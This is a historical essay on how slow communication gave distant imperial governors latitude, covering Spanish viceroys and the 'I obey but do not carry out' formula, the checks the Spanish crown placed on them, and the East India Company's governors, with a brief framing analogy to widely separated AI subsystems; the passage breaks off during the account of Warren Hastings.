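# Communication Lag and the Independence of Distant Governors, with the Analogy to AI Subsystems Separated by Light Delay

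## How slow messages gave governors a free hand

Before the electric telegraph, an order travelled no faster than the ship, horse or runner that carried it. Imperial capitals were weeks or months away from their outer provinces, so the governors, viceroys and army commanders who ruled there in the sovereign's name often had to act before anyone at home knew a decision was needed. Many used that freedom much as their sovereigns would have wished, but others made fortunes, started wars or marched on the capital.

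Historians have long counted distance among the hard limits on imperial power. Scheidel (2020), in *The shape of the Roman world*, calls it "enemy number one", Fernand Braudel's phrase, and Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, call it a tyranny that all empires have to contend with. More recently, this history has also served as an analogy for artificial intelligence. If the parts of a very fast AI system were far enough apart, they would wait a long time, relative to their processing speed, for replies from one another.

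The key quantity is the message lag, the time between sending a question or report and receiving the answer. It is roughly double the one-way travel time, plus the time the ministers took to decide.

### How long an answer took

Dated letters give the most reliable figures for the delay. On 31 August 1770 the viceroy of New Spain, who governed from Mexico City, wrote to the king about the output of silver and mercury. University of Texas Libraries' *Lines of Communication* traces the exchange through the dates that officials wrote in the margins. The king received the letter in January 1771 and asked for a report on profits, and his reply reached the viceroy on 21 June. The exchange took 294 days. News could take even longer to reach places beyond Mexico City. According to El Palacio's *223 Years of Colonial Mail in New Mexico*, the governor there proclaimed a Spanish royal marriage sixteen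 months after the wedding of May 1785. That delay was for a message in one direction, though there was little reason to hurry the news.

In *A Theory of Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that officials seized without orders from home, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson gives communication times for two cases. In 1850, when the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin on the Pacific side of Asia, exchanging a message and reply with St Petersburg took at least five months. In 1852, when Commodore George Lambert set off the Second Anglo-Burmese War on his own initiative, an exchange with London took about four.

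Ramsay (1925), in *The speed of the Roman Imperial post*, adds up the road stages from Rome to Cologne, on the Rhine frontier, and gets 1,242 Roman miles. At the couriers' normal pace of 50 miles a day, a letter took 25 days and a round trip took 50. According to *Sending messages*, a chapter on the history of the post, urgent letters could travel twice as fast, which would halve both times. By Ramsay's distances, a letter to Antioch, in Syria, took about 39 days at the normal pace, allowing two days to cross the Adriatic. The land route through the Balkans took nearly 48 days, but it mattered in winter, when few captains would put to sea.

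The delay depended on how often ships sailed as well as how fast they travelled. In a 1720 agreement, the merchants' guild of Cádiz promised the Spanish crown eight mail ships a year to America. Cid-Rodríguez (2023), in *La expedición de la correspondencia ultramarina y la salvaguarda de las comunicaciones*, finds that the guild never sent more than four or five. An official who missed one could therefore expect to wait two or three months for the next.

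### What fits inside one message lag

Suppose a neighbouring ruler masses troops on the border and will either attack or go home within six weeks. The governor writes to the capital at once, but a reply takes five months. His letter arrives in about the eleventh week, more than a month after the crisis has ended, and the answer reaches him around the twenty-second week, sixteen weeks too late. He must decide alone, even if the law reserves every question of war to the crown, and doing nothing is also a decision. The law still matters because it determines what may happen to him afterwards.

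Whenever a matter resolves in less time than the message lag, the person on the spot decides it. Dividing the lag by the length of a crisis gives the number of such decisions he can make before the first answer arrives. With a lag of twenty-two weeks, three six-week crises can begin and end in turn, and a fourth is more than half over. Each starts where the last ended, so by the time the ministers' advice on the first crisis arrives, the situation it addressed has changed three times.

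| Route | Message lag | Six-week crises that end before the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City to Spain, 1770–71 | 42 weeks | 7 |
| The Amur to St Petersburg, 1850 | at least 22 weeks | 3 |
| Burma to London, 1852 | about 17 weeks | 2 (a third almost over) |
| Antioch to Rome, in the sailing season | about 11 weeks | 1 |
| Cologne to Rome, ordinary post | about 7 weeks | 1 |
| Cologne to Rome, urgent post | about 3½ weeks | 0 |

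The times in the Roman rows are minimums, because they include no delay between the letter's arrival and the emperor's answer. Even so, Rome was in a different position from Madrid or St Petersburg. An emperor who used his fastest couriers could have influenced a six-week crisis on the Rhine, but not one that lasted three weeks.

The American seizure of Spanish Florida in 1818 illustrates the count with real dates. General Andrew Jackson attacked the Spanish fort at St Marks on 6 April, and the news first reached Washington on 4 May, 28 days later, according to the notes in Anderson's book *Inadvertent Expansion*. If President Monroe had sent a stop order that afternoon, and it had travelled as fast as the news, it would have reached Jackson around 1 June. By then Jackson had also taken Pensacola, where his proclamation is dated 29 May.

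Message lag moved fast decisions to the province but left slow ones with the king. Taxes, appointments, mining policy and similar matters develop over years, so a king can direct them by letter even when each exchange takes ten months. New Spain answered the king's request for figures very slowly, but nobody disobeyed it. The viceroy passed the request to the accounting tribunal four days after he received it. The next day the tribunal's ministers undertook to comply, and they had the report ready by 3 September 1771.

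Orders also went out of date on the way. By the time a governor opened a reply to his report, the facts behind it were at least one message lag old. Cid-Rodríguez describes royal orders to America that arrived after events had changed, so that officials ended up deciding for themselves. Ferdinand the Catholic already knew of the problem in 1514, when he created a postmaster for the Indies partly because, over such a distance, business was lost before anyone learned that something had gone wrong. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," said Burke in his *Speech on Conciliation with America* (1775), adding that the lack of a quick explanation on a single point could wreck a whole system. A governor who found one ambiguous word in an otherwise clear order had to guess what it meant or wait months for an answer.

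### Why delay alone does not make a governor disobey

Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here the principal is the king or the ministers in the capital, and the agent is the governor or commander. Anderson argues that delegation causes trouble only when the agent knows more than the principal and the two want different things.

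A governor who knows far more than his king but shares the king's aims will do roughly what the king would have done with the same knowledge. He may misjudge, but so might the king. A governor with aims of his own will find them hard to act on if the king's ministers can see everything he does and answer at once.

Message lag amply meets the first condition, because for months at a time the governor knows what has happened and the ministers do not. Most of what they eventually hear comes from him. Anderson quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who attributed the officers' real power to their monopoly on information, because the men who argued for action also supplied the only facts by which anyone could judge the argument. Lag also keeps ministers from stopping a governor, since their order arrives after he has acted.

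A five-month wait for letters does not supply the second condition, a reason to want a war or a fortune. The motives that Anderson lists for unauthorised conquest would exist at any distance: valuable land, a real threat from the enemy across the border, promotion after a victory, and the glory of conquest.

Distance puts the two parties where they are likely to see things differently. Anderson contrasts the "view from the capital" with the "view from the frontier". Ministers answer for the whole empire. They worry about rival powers, neighbouring territories and politics at home, and any one border quarrel looks small to them, so they tend to prefer caution. The man on the frontier answers for one stretch of it and faces the danger directly, so he tends to prefer acting quickly and hard. Neither has to be dishonest or even mistaken. Lord Ellenborough, governor-general of India, made the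 frontier case in a letter to Queen Victoria in 1843. He argued that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but that in India the British had overthrown every balance and could survive only by staying supreme, so measures unsuited to Europe might be necessary there. He was justifying the conquest of Sind, which had already happened, so his letter was not a neutral description. He may still have believed what he wrote, and it must have been very hard to tell from London whether he did.

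Anderson includes barriers to communication among the reasons the aims of principal and agent diverge, so his two conditions are not wholly separate. A governor who hears local news every day and news from home twice a year may come to want what the people around him want. Lag could then widen a difference that something else began. This seems plausible, though it describes an effect over years of service and is much weaker than the claim that delay alone turns officials against their masters.

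Burke's speech supports the weaker claim. He named six causes of the American colonists' resistance to British rule, and distance came last, after descent, form of government, religion, manners and education. He thought it "hardly less powerful than the rest", but in his account it weakened government, while the other five causes explained why these colonists in particular would take advantage of that weakness.

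### Why ministers could not simply pick, punish or watch

A principal who distrusts his agents can screen candidates for obedience, punish disobedience, and monitor what the agents do. These standard remedies all worked worse at the edge of an empire, for different reasons.

Screening failed mostly because a few ministers had to fill many posts from too few candidates. Anderson points out that the remote posts were often rough and carried little prestige, so there might be no second candidate. Slow messages made a bad choice more damaging, but they did not cause the shortage of candidates.

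Politics at home made it hard to punish an officer who had won territory. He had usually spent the money and the lives already, elites and newspapers rallied to him, and giving the land back looked like weakness. When Tsar Nicholas I learned that Nevelskoi had annexed the Amur without authority, he remarked, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered." Nevelskoi had presented him with a fait accompli, a deed finished before the centre learns of it, which the centre can then only accept or undo. Sometimes the centre did undo it. In 1835 Lord Glenelg, the British colonial secretary, rejected his agents' claim to the Transkei in southern Africa, partly because he thought the land worthless and partly because their treatment of the inhabitants had revolted the public. But frontier officials could often expect backing, and this encouraged them to take risks. Economists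 call this moral hazard, where an agent gambles more freely because the principal will bear the loss.

Delay made punishment slow as well as unpopular. With the same five-month lag, a complaint against a governor takes two and a half months to reach the capital. If the ministers want his side of the story before they act, the question and reply take another five months, and the order of dismissal takes two and a half more. A fair hearing therefore leaves him in office for ten months after the complaint is sent, and for about half of that time he knows he is under suspicion.

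Message lag most directly hindered rulers' monitoring of their governors. Procopius, whom Ramsay quotes, wrote that the earlier Roman emperors set up their courier service partly to learn what their governors were doing. Augustus first stationed young men at short intervals along the military roads. According to Suetonius, he later replaced them with carriages so that a man who had come all the way from the province could answer questions as well as deliver the letter. This gave the emperor an account that the governor didn't fully control. But a messenger who came from Cologne by the ordinary post could still only describe the province as it had been 25 days earlier.

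The British Colonial Office also had too few staff to govern the colonies from London, even with faster messages. Crooks and Parsons note that it had 113 people in 1903, well into the age of the telegraph, and that it supervised while the governor "on the spot" held the administrative authority.

### What governors did with the freedom

A governor has discretion when the centre has granted him the freedom to decide matters locally, or tolerates his doing so. He uses it loyally when he tries to do what he believes the centre would want, even where no order covers the case or an old order no longer fits. Most long-distance rule had to work this way. Crooks and Parsons observe that slow and uncertain communications blur the distinction, which they borrow from the political historian S. E. Finer, between officials who carry out decisions and officials who make them. Some rulers accepted this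 openly. Burke wrote that the Ottoman sultan "governs with a loose rein, that he may govern at all".

Self-enrichment means using the office for private gain. A governor can follow every instruction on war and diplomacy and still take bribes. Crooks and Parsons link self-enrichment to distance from the laws and opinions of home, and cite Burke's charge that servants of the East India Company, the trading company that came to rule much of India, brought back to Britain both their wealth and the vices they had used to acquire it. They also point out that corrupt practices gave local officials and settlers a stake in the empire's survival. Ministers therefore sometimes had reason to tolerate corruption, since ending it could lose the government supporters.

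An unauthorised action is one that an agent takes without orders or against them, while still claiming to serve the centre. Nevelskoi's annexation on the Amur is an example. According to the Presidential Library's *Nikolayevsky Post on Amur founded*, the tsar sent him to the Far East in June 1850, and in August he raised the Russian flag on the river and made his announcement on behalf of the Russian government. He had been ordered to go there but not to annex territory. If he had asked for permission that August, he could not have had an answer before January. *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson, 2023) finds that nearly a quarter of important great-power expansions began with unauthorised action. Ministers often approved such actions afterwards, so whether an action counts as unauthorised has to depend on what the agent was allowed to do when he acted, not on later approval.

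In a revolt, the agent stops claiming to serve the centre. A governor who attempts usurpation, meaning he tries to take over the centre, must eventually bring his army across the distance that sheltered him. If he tries to secede instead, distance continues to help him throughout the fight. Colonists can also secede without their governor. When Burke spoke in 1775, Massachusetts had gone nearly a year without a governor, and Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, had reported that people obeyed the colonists' new institutions far better than they had ever obeyed the old government.

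## Spanish viceroys and the formula "I obey but do not carry out"

Viceroys governed New Spain (Mexico and much of the land around it) for the king from 1535 to 1821, and Peru from the 1540s. An answer from Spain took most of a year to reach them, and often longer. *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a translation of a 1960 article by the American historian John Leddy Phelan, puts an exchange of letters with the Council of the Indies, which ran the colonies from Spain, at one to two years. Yet in nearly three centuries no viceroy in America led a revolt against the king, partly because officials had a lawful procedure for leaving a royal order undone.

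### The king's stand-in

The Spanish crown already used viceroys in Aragon and the Mediterranean because local constitutions there required the king's presence and he could not be everywhere. Eissa-Barroso (2017), in *The Spanish Monarchy and the Creation of the Viceroyalty of New Granada*, argues that the crown faced no such requirement in America and sent viceroys there to cope with distance. A law of 1588 empowered them to do whatever the king would do if he governed in person. Disobeying a viceroy became the same offence as disobeying the king.

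In practice the viceroy was governor, commander of the troops, the king's deputy in church appointments, and president of the audiencia, the province's high court, which also advised him. Each office had limits. Antonio de Mendoza, the first viceroy of New Spain, presided over the court in Mexico City but had no vote in its judgements because he was not a lawyer, and his successors received the same instruction. From 1555 the normal term was three years, though the crown often renewed it. A viceroy could make short-term policy in the king's name, but the king and his councils had to ratify it.

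He had wide discretion, but within rules written by men who had mostly never seen the place. According to Phelan, the Council liked uniformity and often sent the same decree to every audiencia in the empire. At times it treated the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. An order could therefore be wrong on arrival because the facts had changed during the crossing, or because it had never suited the province.

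### Obeying without carrying out

In Spanish legal usage, the two verbs in *obedezco pero no cumplo* described separate acts. To obey an order was to acknowledge the king's right to give it, and to carry it out was to put that particular command into effect. The English translation, "I obey but do not comply," obscures this distinction and sounds as if it mocks the king.

When a royal order arrived, the viceroy and judges showed their obedience by kissing the paper and holding it above their heads as a mark of respect for the king. If they thought the order would cause an injustice or serious unrest, they then suspended its execution. They had to write to the Council at once to justify the suspension and explain what the king could not have known. The Council could amend the order in light of their letter or send it again unchanged. If it came back unchanged, Phelan notes, the viceroy and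 judges could suspend it a second time and hope the matter would be forgotten.

The reasoning came from Roman law, which held that a prince cannot command an injustice. If his order would produce one, somebody must have misinformed him, and a loyal servant ought to correct him. Gloël and Morong Reyes (2025) trace these ideas well beyond the viceroys, to several territories of the monarchy where subjects appealed to an absent and misinformed king to restore justice. Eissa-Barroso cites two laws in the crown's own code for the Indies and says that viceroys were expected, not just allowed, to suspend harmful commands. Golding, in *The King's Living Image*, a review of a book on the viceroys of Mexico, grants that officials could abuse the privilege but sees its purpose as protecting justice in a broader sense than the letter of a single decree.

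The procedure was effective mostly because messages were slow. If an exchange took 294 days, as one did in 1770–71, an order that the viceroy suspended on arrival stayed out of effect for nearly ten months before a reply could reach him. If the Council insisted and he suspended it again, the total passed nineteen months. If an exchange took two years, the top of Phelan's range, two suspensions lasted four years, which was longer than a standard term of office, so a viceroy could leave the problem to his successor without ever having refused the order.

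Without the formula, a viceroy who received a stale order could carry it out and do damage he could foresee, or ignore it and become a disobedient subject. If he ignored it, he had good reason to hide what he had done, and he might have felt he had little left to lose by going further. The formula let him refuse the order legally and obliged him to report. The Council got its order back with newer facts, after a delay of one message lag.

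The formula permitted only inaction, though, so nobody could use it to start a war. It worked only for matters that could wait a year or two. The existing arrangement continued during the wait, which suited those who profited from it.

Phelan's best example shows how much that last point could matter. An epidemic in 1576–79 killed a large part of Mexico's Indian population, while the number of Spaniards and people of mixed descent kept growing and much farmland in central Mexico switched from maize to livestock. Officials obtained labour through the *repartimiento*, a system of compulsory drafts, but by the early 1590s the drafts could not supply enough workers even for the tasks officials ranked first. In November 1601 and again in May 1609, the crown in Spain ordered drastic cuts to the Indians' labour. The Council felt a duty to recent converts and some compassion for people dying of hunger,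 disease and overwork, and it also wanted to preserve the colony's workforce.

The viceroys and the judges did not dispute any of this. But they believed that carrying out the orders would turn the threat of hunger in the towns into famine, so they obeyed and did not carry them out. They may have been right about the famine. However, the men who made this forecast ate what the drafted labourers grew, and the labourers suffered from the delay.

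### The New Laws in Mexico and Peru

The hardest test of the procedure came early, with the New Laws, which the emperor Charles V, also king of Spain, issued in November 1542 to protect the Indians of America. The articles that caused the trouble concerned the *encomienda*, a grant that gave a settler the tribute, and often the labour, of certain Indian communities. Charles banned new grants and ordered that existing ones return to the crown when the holder died, so settlers could no longer leave them to their children. Officials and churchmen had to give theirs up at once. Another article took the grants of anyone implicated in the recent civil war between the conquerors of Peru, Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro. Read strictly, it applied to almost every Spaniard of any standing in that country.

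The crown sent an inspector, Francisco Tello de Sandoval, to Mexico to apply the laws. He arrived in 1544, when Mendoza had been viceroy for nine years. Tello published the laws, as he had to, but with the settlers in uproar he suspended the most radical articles and reported to the Council. The settlers sent delegates across the Atlantic to plead their case, and Tello himself recommended changes. In October 1545 Charles, persuaded in part by Tello, revoked the article that ended inheritance, although Mexico had not rebelled.

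Peru got its first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, in the same year and with the same laws. He began to enforce them on his way to Lima. Settlers begged him to suspend the articles and write home, but he held that his orders were to execute the laws. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, believed that the governorship of Peru was his by inheritance, and he gathered armed settlers at Cuzco. In September 1544 the judges of Lima's new audiencia, who had crossed the ocean with the viceroy to support his government, arrested him and put him on a ship. Pizarro marched into Lima the following month, and the judges, with his army in the streets, recognised him as governor. Núñez Vela got free, landed in the north and raised troops. He died in battle near Quito on 18 January 1546.

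Charles had revoked the article on inheritance three months earlier, on 20 October, in the Low Countries, and the news could not have reached Quito in time. Even if it had, it might not have saved the viceroy, because the war had become a fight over who governed Peru. But the war had begun with his refusal to follow Tello's example in Mexico and wait for an answer.

The formula was only one reason for the difference between Mexico and Peru. The article on the civil war made the laws far harsher in Peru. The settlers there had been fighting each other for years, still had their weapons, and had a leader with a famous name in Gonzalo Pizarro. Mendoza knew his province and its influential people, while Núñez Vela was a stranger with a short temper. Still, a suspension gave the angry settlers of Mexico an alternative to fighting, which Núñez Vela did not offer in Peru. The settlers of Mexico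 could petition with a fair chance of success and keep their grants in the meantime.

The revolt came from settlers who stood to lose property and from a claimant to the governorship, not from the viceroy, who was if anything too obedient. The judges arrested and removed the viceroy while claiming to act for the king, which makes the arrest an unauthorised action rather than a revolt. Even Pizarro sent envoys to Spain to ask for confirmation of his post, and he never made himself king of Peru, though some of his followers urged him to. But he had made war on the viceroy and went on holding the country after killing him, which in practice was close to secession.

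### La Gasca's blank sheets

Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer, recovered Peru. The government in Spain chose him before it knew that Núñez Vela was dead. He took no army but asked for powers that no viceroy had: to pardon any crime, raise troops and declare war, draw on the treasury, appoint and dismiss officials, and grant *encomiendas*. He also carried blank sheets that the emperor had signed. His title was only president of the audiencia, and he refused a salary.

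Most of this would have been unnecessary with a shorter message lag. La Gasca was going to bargain with rebels, and if he had to write to Spain before offering a pardon, the offer would come about a year late. The blank sheets let him settle terms and produce a matching royal order the same day. The crown dealt with the delay by giving up control over the details and relying on its choice of negotiator.

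He crossed in the summer of 1546 and only then learned of the viceroy's death. At Panama he found Pizarro's fleet, whose officers controlled the sea route to Peru. La Gasca could offer them pardons and show them that Charles had already revoked the hated article, and by November they had gone over to him. He landed in Peru in 1547 and gathered an army as he moved inland. When the two sides met near Cuzco in April 1548, so many of Pizarro's men defected that there was hardly a battle. La Gasca had Pizarro executed the next day.

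He then divided *encomiendas* among the men who had come over to his side, before sailing for home in 1550. He gave up something close to the king's full authority, and a victorious army, in the richest province in America. His prospects lay in Spain, where he became a bishop. The settlers lost their leader but won the argument over inheritance that had started the conflict.

### The viceroy's rivals and judges

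When a viceroy suspended an order as unworkable, the Council was relying on the word of the person who did not want to apply it, and it could not inspect the conditions itself. The crown therefore made sure that the viceroy was never its only correspondent.

The audiencia was the viceroy's closest rival. The crown appointed its judges, and they wrote to the Council without going through him. They heard appeals against his decisions and took over the government if he died in office. The treasury officials managed the king's revenues and also answered to Spain, as did the bishops, who were willing to set the Council against the viceroy. Town councils, holders of *encomiendas* and private citizens sent petitions too, which fill the Archive of the Indies in Seville. Phelan quotes the historian Clarence Haring, who thought the crown had overlapped these jurisdictions on purpose, to stop any official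 from gaining too much prestige or slipping into fraud.

None of these letters travelled faster than the viceroy's, so the Council was still reading about the previous year's events. But it had several accounts of them, written by people who disliked one another, and something could stay hidden from it only if all of them kept quiet.

The crown also had two formal ways of examining an official. One was the *visita*, in which an inspector came from Spain, usually because something had gone wrong, and investigated in secret while the officials were still in their posts. An inspector with a general commission could question anyone, up to the viceroy and the archbishop. Phelan thinks it is debatable whether the inspector or the viceroy was in charge during the inspection.

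All royal appointees except the clergy had to undergo a *residencia* at the end of their term. A specially appointed judge held a public inquiry and took evidence of illegal acts from anyone who brought it. He heard the official's defence, passed sentence and sent his findings to the Council for review. Serious offenders could expect heavy fines, confiscation or prison. According to Eissa-Barroso, viceroys were originally exempt, but those in America lost the exemption while those in Italy and Aragon kept it. The crown seems to have felt that it most needed this control in America, where it was least able to observe its officials.

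A trial at the end of the term also suits slow messages better than supervision does. It could deter a viceroy without anyone in Spain having to catch him in time, as long as he remembered that everyone he wronged would eventually be able to bring a complaint against him in court.

The crown also restricted a viceroy's private life to keep him from becoming part of the local elite. He could not accept presents, visit members of the elite, attend their weddings and funerals, or stand godfather to their children. Ambition also discouraged local ties, because the better posts were elsewhere and the crown handed them out. In *Cosmopolitanism, Mobility, and Royal Officials in the Making of the Spanish Empire*, Polo y La Borda Ramos (2017) studies the seventeenth-century district governors and magistrates who moved between America, Asia, Africa and Europe in the king's service. He argues that this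 constant movement helped hold the empire together. An official who expected to be in Manila in three years, and hoped for Lima after that, had little reason to risk his life for the independence of Quito.

### How well the checks worked

Nobody seems to have counted how often these procedures changed an official's behaviour, so the evidence consists of cases and opinions. The most quoted opinion comes from the Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, who was himself one of the officials the procedures were meant to deter. He compared the *visita* and the *residencia* to gusts of wind in streets and squares, which raise dust and rubbish and make everybody cover their heads. Phelan also points out that the Council often reversed or altered sentences passed in America. He suggests that either the judges had been settling scores or the accused had friends at court.

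The checks failed most plainly over private gain. Viceroys appointed the district magistrates, and the crown wanted them to use these posts to reward deserving local families and so bind them to the king. Cañeque (2005), in *De parientes, criados y gracias*, describes how the viceroys instead gave the posts to the retinues they had brought from Spain. In 1619 the crown forbade viceroys to appoint relatives or members of their households, and it required appointees to satisfy a senior judge that they were neither. In 1660 Indians at Tehuantepec, in southern Mexico, killed their magistrate. The Council of the Indies blamed abuses by such magistrates, and blamed the viceroys for choosing their own people. Cañeque (2001), in *Cultura vicerregia y Estado colonial*, uses the Council's papers to show that the councillors reissued the old rules while admitting among themselves that nobody would obey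 them. They considered taking the appointments away from the viceroys but decided against it, because a viceroy with nothing to give would no longer look like a king. Late in the century, the crown took over many of these posts in order to sell them.

Delay had little to do with that failure. The Council had known about the abuse for decades and tolerated it because the same patronage sustained the viceroy's authority.

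The rival institutions were better at stopping a viceroy who overreached, though they sometimes went too far. After a riot in Mexico City on 15 January 1624, the audiencia deposed the viceroy, the Marquis of Gelves. An anonymous pamphlet in the judges' defence, which Cañeque analyses, accuses Gelves of blocking appeals to the court, imposing a tax without consent and holding back letters addressed to the king. The last charge is significant because a viceroy who controlled the mail would have disabled most of the other checks. A royal decree told the judges to give in to the viceroy whenever they disagreed, but the pamphleteer argued that it did not apply if giving in would cause unrest. Viceroys used much the same argument to suspend the king's orders.

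In 1715 judges in Santa Fe de Bogotá likewise overthrew the president who governed New Granada, in the north of South America. Counting the arrest of Núñez Vela in Lima, this is the third case here in which a court that the crown had set beside a governor removed him. This was a disruptive way to keep governors loyal, but the removals show how hard it would have been for any governor to bring his own government with him into a revolt.

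Two questions from the last years of Spanish rule show how long a viceroy normally waited for an answer from Spain. In 1814, when insurgents had cut the roads between Mexico City and the far north, the viceroy gave the generals there extraordinary powers. After the roads reopened, the generals kept granting posts, promotions and pensions, and they asked the king directly to approve them. The next viceroy, Juan Ruiz de Apodaca, found out because they still had to file copies of their orders with his secretariat. *The New Spanish Viceroy as a Node in the Government Correspondence* (Díaz Barrera, 2024) dates Apodaca's complaint to 28 February 1817 and the king's ruling in his favour to 6 October 1818. A similar question, about an official in Yucatán who was bypassing him, went unanswered from August 1818 to July 1819.

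So the first ruling took nineteen months, and the order still had to cross the ocean. The letter of 1770 had reached the king in four or five months. If Apodaca's letter travelled about as fast, ministers in Spain held it for over a year, and a faster ship would have made little difference. The generals kept the freedom they had been given when messages could not get through, even after messages began to arrive.

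### Phelan's theory and Cañeque's objection

Phelan argued that the Spanish colonial system needed the gap between law and practice, which older historians had tended to treat as a failure. He borrowed the idea from Andre Gunder Frank, an economist who had studied Soviet industry. In Frank's model, superiors set many targets that cannot all be met together and leave the priorities vague. Subordinates choose which targets to meet based on local conditions and their guess about what their superiors really care about, but they can still be punished for missing any of the others.

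Phelan found the same pattern in Spanish America. The crown told a viceroy to protect the Indians and also to keep the colony profitable, which meant making the Indians work. He could not fully do both, and having to choose between them gave him flexibility. It also meant he was always in breach of some rule. Whenever the Council was displeased with him, an inspector or a trial judge could cite the rule he had neglected, so the crown kept its authority without directing him from day to day. Phelan suggested that distance and slow letters played the same role in the Spanish case as rapid change did for Frank's factory managers.

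Phelan's clever theory explains how a government that receives all its news late can still make its officials nervous. But it rests on a large assumption, that officials feared selective punishment enough to keep guessing what Madrid wanted. The labour orders of 1601 and 1609 illustrate the flexibility well, but there is less evidence of the fear, and Montesclaros does not sound afraid. Phelan himself presented the theory as a working hypothesis and said he had few new data to offer.

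Cañeque's more basic objection is that historians have misread the viceroys by treating them as the top officials of a colonial state. He lists a later book of Phelan's among the works that credit that state with a solid bureaucracy. He argues that nobody in the Spanish world of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had the idea of a state as an impersonal entity, separate from the ruler, to which everyone owed loyalty. People thought of the political community as a human body, with the king as its head and the courts, towns and church as members that had their own rights and work. A head that did everything would have been monstrous; its job was to keep the members in harmony by giving each its due, which is what people then meant by justice.

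On this view, a viceroy who suspended an order was acting as the king's "living image", doing what a just king would do if he were there, rather than trading one target against another like a bureaucrat. Cañeque sums up the formula as absolute obedience with limited execution, and says that all the "absolute" monarchies of the time had this gap between their authority and their power. The gap was therefore not a symptom of Spanish decline, and the quarrels between viceroys, judges and bishops were not a malfunction.

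The two historians largely agree on what officials did. Cañeque better explains the wording of the formula. If it were only a device for balancing competing targets, it is hard to see why officials would bother to say "I obey" or kiss the paper. Phelan is more useful on the practical questions of who could report whom and what happened to them afterwards. A shared idea of justice would not have been enough for the Council to discover that Gelves was holding back its mail.

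### Why independence waited until after 1808

Spanish America remained under the crown for nearly three hundred years and broke away after the government in Spain had collapsed. If long delays made colonies break away, it should have done so in the sixteenth century, when the crown's hold was newest and letters travelled no faster than they did later.

In May 1808 Napoleon forced Charles IV and his son Ferdinand VII to give up the Spanish throne and gave it to his brother Joseph. Spaniards who rejected Joseph set up resistance committees called juntas, then a central junta to speak for them all, and after that a regency. The king was now a prisoner in France, and several rivals claimed his authority. Officials in America could not solve this problem with the old formula, which relied on there being a king to obey and someone to whom they could return a suspended order.

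In Mexico City the town council argued that, with no king on the throne, authority fell to the kingdom's own institutions, and the viceroy, José de Iturrigaray, seemed ready to call an assembly. In September 1808 a group of Spanish-born merchants who suspected him of planning to break away from Spain seized him in his palace. The judges of the audiencia approved, acting again as a check on the viceroy but now without a functioning king to report to.

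Communication delay affected the course of the crisis. The central junta broke up at the end of January 1810. The news reached Caracas in April and Buenos Aires in May, and in each city the leading citizens replaced the Spanish authorities with their own junta within about a week. They did not yet declare independence, but claimed to be keeping the country for the captive Ferdinand. This claim was not absurd under the old theory that they owed loyalty to him in person, not to whichever committee now sat in Cádiz. Cañeque's argument concerns the previous two centuries, so applying it to 1810 is a stretch, but it fits what the juntas said about themselves.

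The slow post determined when each city heard the news and gave the new juntas months before anyone in Spain could respond, though it did not create the vacancy. The delay mostly hurt the viceroys. Those in Buenos Aires and Bogotá lost their posts to the juntas, while the viceroy of Peru fought for Spain.

Ferdinand came back in 1814 and recovered much of the continent for a time, which suggests that many Americans still saw some value in the link. In New Spain it lasted until 1821. On 5 July of that year royalist officers, dissatisfied with how Apodaca was handling a new rising, deposed him as well and put a general in his place. Juan O'Donojú, whom Madrid had already sent to take over, landed a few weeks later and found most of the country lost. In August he signed a treaty recognising Mexican independence, though he had no authority to do so. The Spanish parliament rejected it in February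 1822, more than four months after the new government had moved into Mexico City.

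## The East India Company's governors in India

The East India Company's governors in India went further than the Spanish viceroys, who could lawfully leave an order undone but had no procedure for starting a war. The Company's governors started several wars and annexed a good deal of land that their superiors in London had said they did not want. The Company had received its royal charter in 1600. By 1765 its troops had beaten the rulers of Bengal, and the Mughal emperor had granted it the right to collect the revenue there. A committee of businessmen in London was now responsible for one of the richest provinces in Asia, about six months away by ship.

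### Who gave the orders

The Company's shareholders, called Proprietors, elected twenty-four Directors. Six stepped down each year, but their colleagues almost always arranged for them to return a year later, so Directors held their seats practically for life (Philips, 1940, *The East India Company 1784-1834*). From 1774 the Directors' chief agent was the governor-general in Calcutta, who also had some authority over the Company's other governments at Madras and Bombay.

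In 1784 Parliament placed a six-member Board of Control above the Directors (the *1784 India Act*). The members changed with the government of the day, and in practice the president exercised the Board's powers. The Directors kept the right to hire the Company's staff and to draft most letters to India, but the Board could alter the drafts. On war and diplomacy, the Board sent its own dispatches through a Secret Committee of no more than three Directors. The Directors formally appointed the governor-general, but ministers usually chose him. Either the government or the Directors could recall him, so he answered to both, and they often disagreed.

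The governors' letters went around the Cape of Good Hope. According to Erikson and Bearman's *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), the Company's men in Asia were six to eight months from any central authority. A question and its answer therefore spent twelve to sixteen months at sea. Urgent letters sometimes went overland through the Middle East and arrived sooner.

Ordinary business also had to go through the offices in London. According to Philips, the clerks rarely took less than six months to collect the papers and write a first draft, and the Board usually kept the draft for another three or four. With the voyages included, the message lag was about twenty-one months at best and more than two years at worst. By 1807 there was also a two-year backlog of unanswered letters.

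In August 1829 the Company's chairmen described the system to Lord Ellenborough, then president of the Board, as "a Government of checks". They admitted that instructions rarely reached India in time to be useful, except on general policy and personal cases. They still thought it worth commenting on what a governor had done, because the comments would serve as rules for the future.

The 1784 Act also declared schemes of conquest contrary to the wish, honour and policy of the nation, and it forbade the governor-general to begin hostilities without the consent of the Directors or their Secret Committee. He could fight without their consent if an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British or an ally the Company had promised by treaty to defend. Because an answer took a year to arrive, this exception mattered more than the rule. Only the governor-general was in a position to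 judge whether an Indian ruler was preparing to attack, and he could widen the exception by signing treaties to defend more allies.

### Warren Hastings and his council

Warren Hastings took over the government of Bengal in 1772 and became the first governor-general two years later. Parliament had given him a council of four and required him to accept the majority's decision. Three of the four arrived from England in October 1774 and began opposing nearly everything he did.

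When the new members of Warren Hastings's council arrived in 1774, they first objected to a war that had already ended. Earlier that year, Hastings had hired out Company troops to the Nawab of Oudh, who wanted to conquer his neighbours, the Rohillas. The Directors in London also disapproved, but by the time they could tell Hastings, the campaign was long finished and the nawab owed the Company for it.

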